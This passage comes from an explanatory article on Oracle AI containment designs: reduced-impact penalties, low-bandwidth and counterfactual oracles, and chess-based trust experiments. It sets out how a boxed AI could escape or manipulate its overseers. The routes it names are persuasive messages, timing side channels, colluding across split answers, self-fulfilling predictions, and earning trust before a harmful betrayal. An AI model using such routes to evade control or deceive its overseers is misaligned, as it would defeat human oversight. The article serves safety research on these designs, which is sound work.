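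Designers can remove this extra information by storing the answer and releasing it at a fixed time, whether the AI finished after one minute or fifty-nine. Christiano's register already works like this, since people read it only after the hour. If the AI sends nothing, designers also have to release a default answer at that time. Otherwise silence becomes a third possible message, and a yes-or-no answer carries about 1.6 bits instead of 1. All messages should also be the same length, because allowing any length up to ten bits, instead of exactly ten, roughly doubles the number of possible messages.

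### One stock in a thousand

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a task well suited to a narrow channel, in which the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the switching event fails and the AI stays off, a random process picks the stock instead. The designers wait to see how the chosen stock performs, and if it outperforms all the others, they announce that the advice was good.

The penalty then compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. Without the AI, they would make it one time in a thousand. The AI therefore has to make the world look like one in which a random choice happened to be the best. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes people more likely to get a result they could have got by luck.

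Making the announcement the AI's goal would be dangerous, since the AI might find a way to make people say the advice was good whatever happened to the stock. Using the announcement as a condition for the comparison is much safer, because in the world without the AI, people make it only when the stock has really won.

Choosing one stock out of a thousand takes about ten bits. If buying a random stock caused a disaster one time in a billion, the AI's choice could raise the risk to at most one in a million. The same choice could raise the chance of picking the best stock from one in a thousand to nearly 1.

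Armstrong and Levinstein also considered adding something to the box, such as a chatbot or a person sworn to silence, that could write a sensible message if the AI stayed off. A sensible message would then not prove that the AI had run. But if the penalty covered the content of the message, the AI would have a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more. Making the comparison depend on the announcement avoids this.

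### A laser aimed by two AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein split the forty bits needed to aim the laser between two AIs, Alice and Bob, each with its own switching event. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate, but each AI's objective covers only what happens if the other is off.

If Bob is off, the laser gets no y-coordinate and misses, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate without changing the future much. The same is true of Bob and the y-coordinate if Alice is off. In reality, both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser hits its target. If Alice escaped, it would change the world even with Bob off, and would incur the full penalty.

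This doesn't work if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as though the other were switched off, even while it could see the other working, and might invent complicated explanations for what it saw. Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined.

Even without meeting Bob, Alice could build a machine that sends the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something quite different if Bob is on. Alice has no reason to prevent the second outcome, because it doesn't care about worlds where Bob is on.

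Armstrong and Levinstein found a similar problem when they tried to extend the idea. They wanted each AI to learn a general concept of low impact from worlds where the other AI was off, then apply it when both were on. But "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also counts as low impact in the worlds the AI learns from. They found no easy way to rule out such artificial concepts.

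Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised another objection in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, a "correct x-coordinate" might work by some unintended mechanism. For example, if the designers define the correct number as the one most likely to result in the comet's destruction, the AI might choose a number because of how the laser's operators would react to it rather than because it points at the comet.

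Kosoy's alternative is to give a mathematical model of the laser and the comet to an oracle that only does mathematics. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses oracles of this kind. An answer would then be correct if it solved the equations, regardless of its effect on people. But somebody has to write the model first, and in Armstrong's example people lack the data to aim the laser precisely. If the missing data are what they need the AI for, a mathematical oracle may not be enough.

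### Choosing from a list of safe answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes, more pessimistically, that an oracle earns its highest possible reward by escaping. It also assumes that the oracle's box is perfect except that at least one of the messages it could write would persuade or trick people into releasing it.

A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that the designers consider safe. For more general questions, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. But length alone is a poor guide to danger, because one bit can do great harm if people have agreed to launch a missile when the oracle says "yes".

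For a question about which stock will do best over the next week, the reward could be

R = (L − r)/(L − 1),

where L is the number of stocks on the list and r is the position in which the chosen stock finishes. The best stock earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0. (This R is a reward, unlike the penalty R in Armstrong's earlier designs.)

Some answers are harder to judge. If people fund only the research project the oracle recommends, they can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project, chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

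The oracle must also optimize only for its reward for the current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers think five bits are safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each oracle can send 32 different messages, but together they can send 1,024, and each could supply half of a message that gets them both released.

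If the designers can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they run the second, the two have no opportunity to collude. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* had similarly warned that AIs given separate parts of a large problem might coordinate their answers as if they were a single AI answering the whole question.

A low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own predictions come true. If it names a stock and investors trust it, they may buy that stock and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

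### An oracle that assumes nobody will read its answer

Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, allows much longer messages. It tries to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate people instead of its ability. Most of the time, the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and then read its answer. Occasionally, a random *erasure event* hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for an accurate prediction.

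The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. If F is the quantity people want to know and o is the oracle's prediction, the reward after an erasure could be

−(F − o)².

The oracle maximises this, on average, by predicting the expected value of F if nobody reads the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6.

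As the network trained, its error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others, because it was predicting what would have happened without its influence. For the same company, an oracle's published prediction would come true only if it was 10.5, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The experiment shows the difference between the two kinds of prediction, but the network was too simple to try to escape or deceive anyone.

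*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a diagram of what affects the reward. Events in the actual world, where people read the answer, don't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them. This is especially useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop themselves from coming true. An oracle rewarded for being right after people have read its warning would be penalised whenever they prevented the disaster. The 2021 design also requires no erasures in the real world, because they happen only in the imaginary world that the AI uses for planning.

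If real erasures happen 1 per cent of the time, people have to go without an answer one time in a hundred. They can't simply put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's prediction would account for this and might describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

The automatic system also needs an outcome to measure. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's prediction. The oracle must also be unable to influence the system, because influence would give it another way to earn a reward without being accurate.

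A counterfactual oracle can still do harm by accident, because its reward doesn't discourage truthful answers that people would misuse. If its real goal differs from the one its designers intended, its long messages are more dangerous than a low-bandwidth oracle's short ones.

### Practising with chess oracles

People might learn to handle untrustworthy advice by practising on a narrower system. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of oracle to advise a weaker chess player, one to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player doesn't know which kind is giving the advice, and following it blindly would be worse than ignoring it. The paper, which Armstrong co-wrote, contains no experiment.

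Sometimes it makes sense to trust an oracle that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors. Guessing wins 10 per cent of the time. If there is a 15 per cent chance the oracle is friendly, following its advice wins 15 per cent of the time. In general, with N doors, the player should follow the advice if the chance the oracle is friendly is greater than 1/N. This works only because opening a wrong door does so little harm. If some of the doors hid bombs, following the advice could be a terrible idea.

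Miller and colleagues also consider whether a friendly oracle can prove that it is friendly. In one game, the player opens two doors in turn. One door has a great prize behind it, another has a small prize, and the rest have nothing. A friendly oracle can point to the great prize first. A hostile oracle would not give up the great prize to gain the player's trust about the small one, so a player who finds the great prize can safely follow the oracle's advice about the second door.

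Now suppose that another door hides a trap, which works only if the player opens that door second and does much more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle would give away the prize to win the player's trust, then recommend the trap. Its good first advice would therefore not prove that it was friendly. People who rely on an oracle's record of good answers face the same danger if a later answer can do more harm than all the earlier ones did good.

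The proposed experiments would vary the length of the messages, the difference in skill and the chance that the oracle is friendly. Finding that players had to ignore an oracle with a 40 per cent chance of being friendly would be worse news than finding that they could safely use one with a 20 per cent chance. Miller and colleagues warn that practice in these experiments would not help against an oracle powerful enough to hack its users' brains.

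*Deception Chess*, a forum post from 2023, reports a small test in which three people advised a weaker chess player during a game against a computer. One adviser was honest and two were dishonest. The player won after about two and a half hours, but thought one of the dishonest advisers was 70 per cent likely to be the honest one.

That adviser had planned to build trust and then betray the player, but the computer played so badly that he never got the chance. At one point, he invented a danger to steer the player away from what looked like the best move. Later analysis showed that the danger was real and that his warning may have saved the player from losing.

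In a second game, the player was new to chess and the gap in skill was wider. The player lost after a disastrous move that the honest adviser had strongly opposed, though time was short and the player was confused about the notation. The organiser ran only two games, which is far too few to show whether people can safely use advice from a superintelligence.
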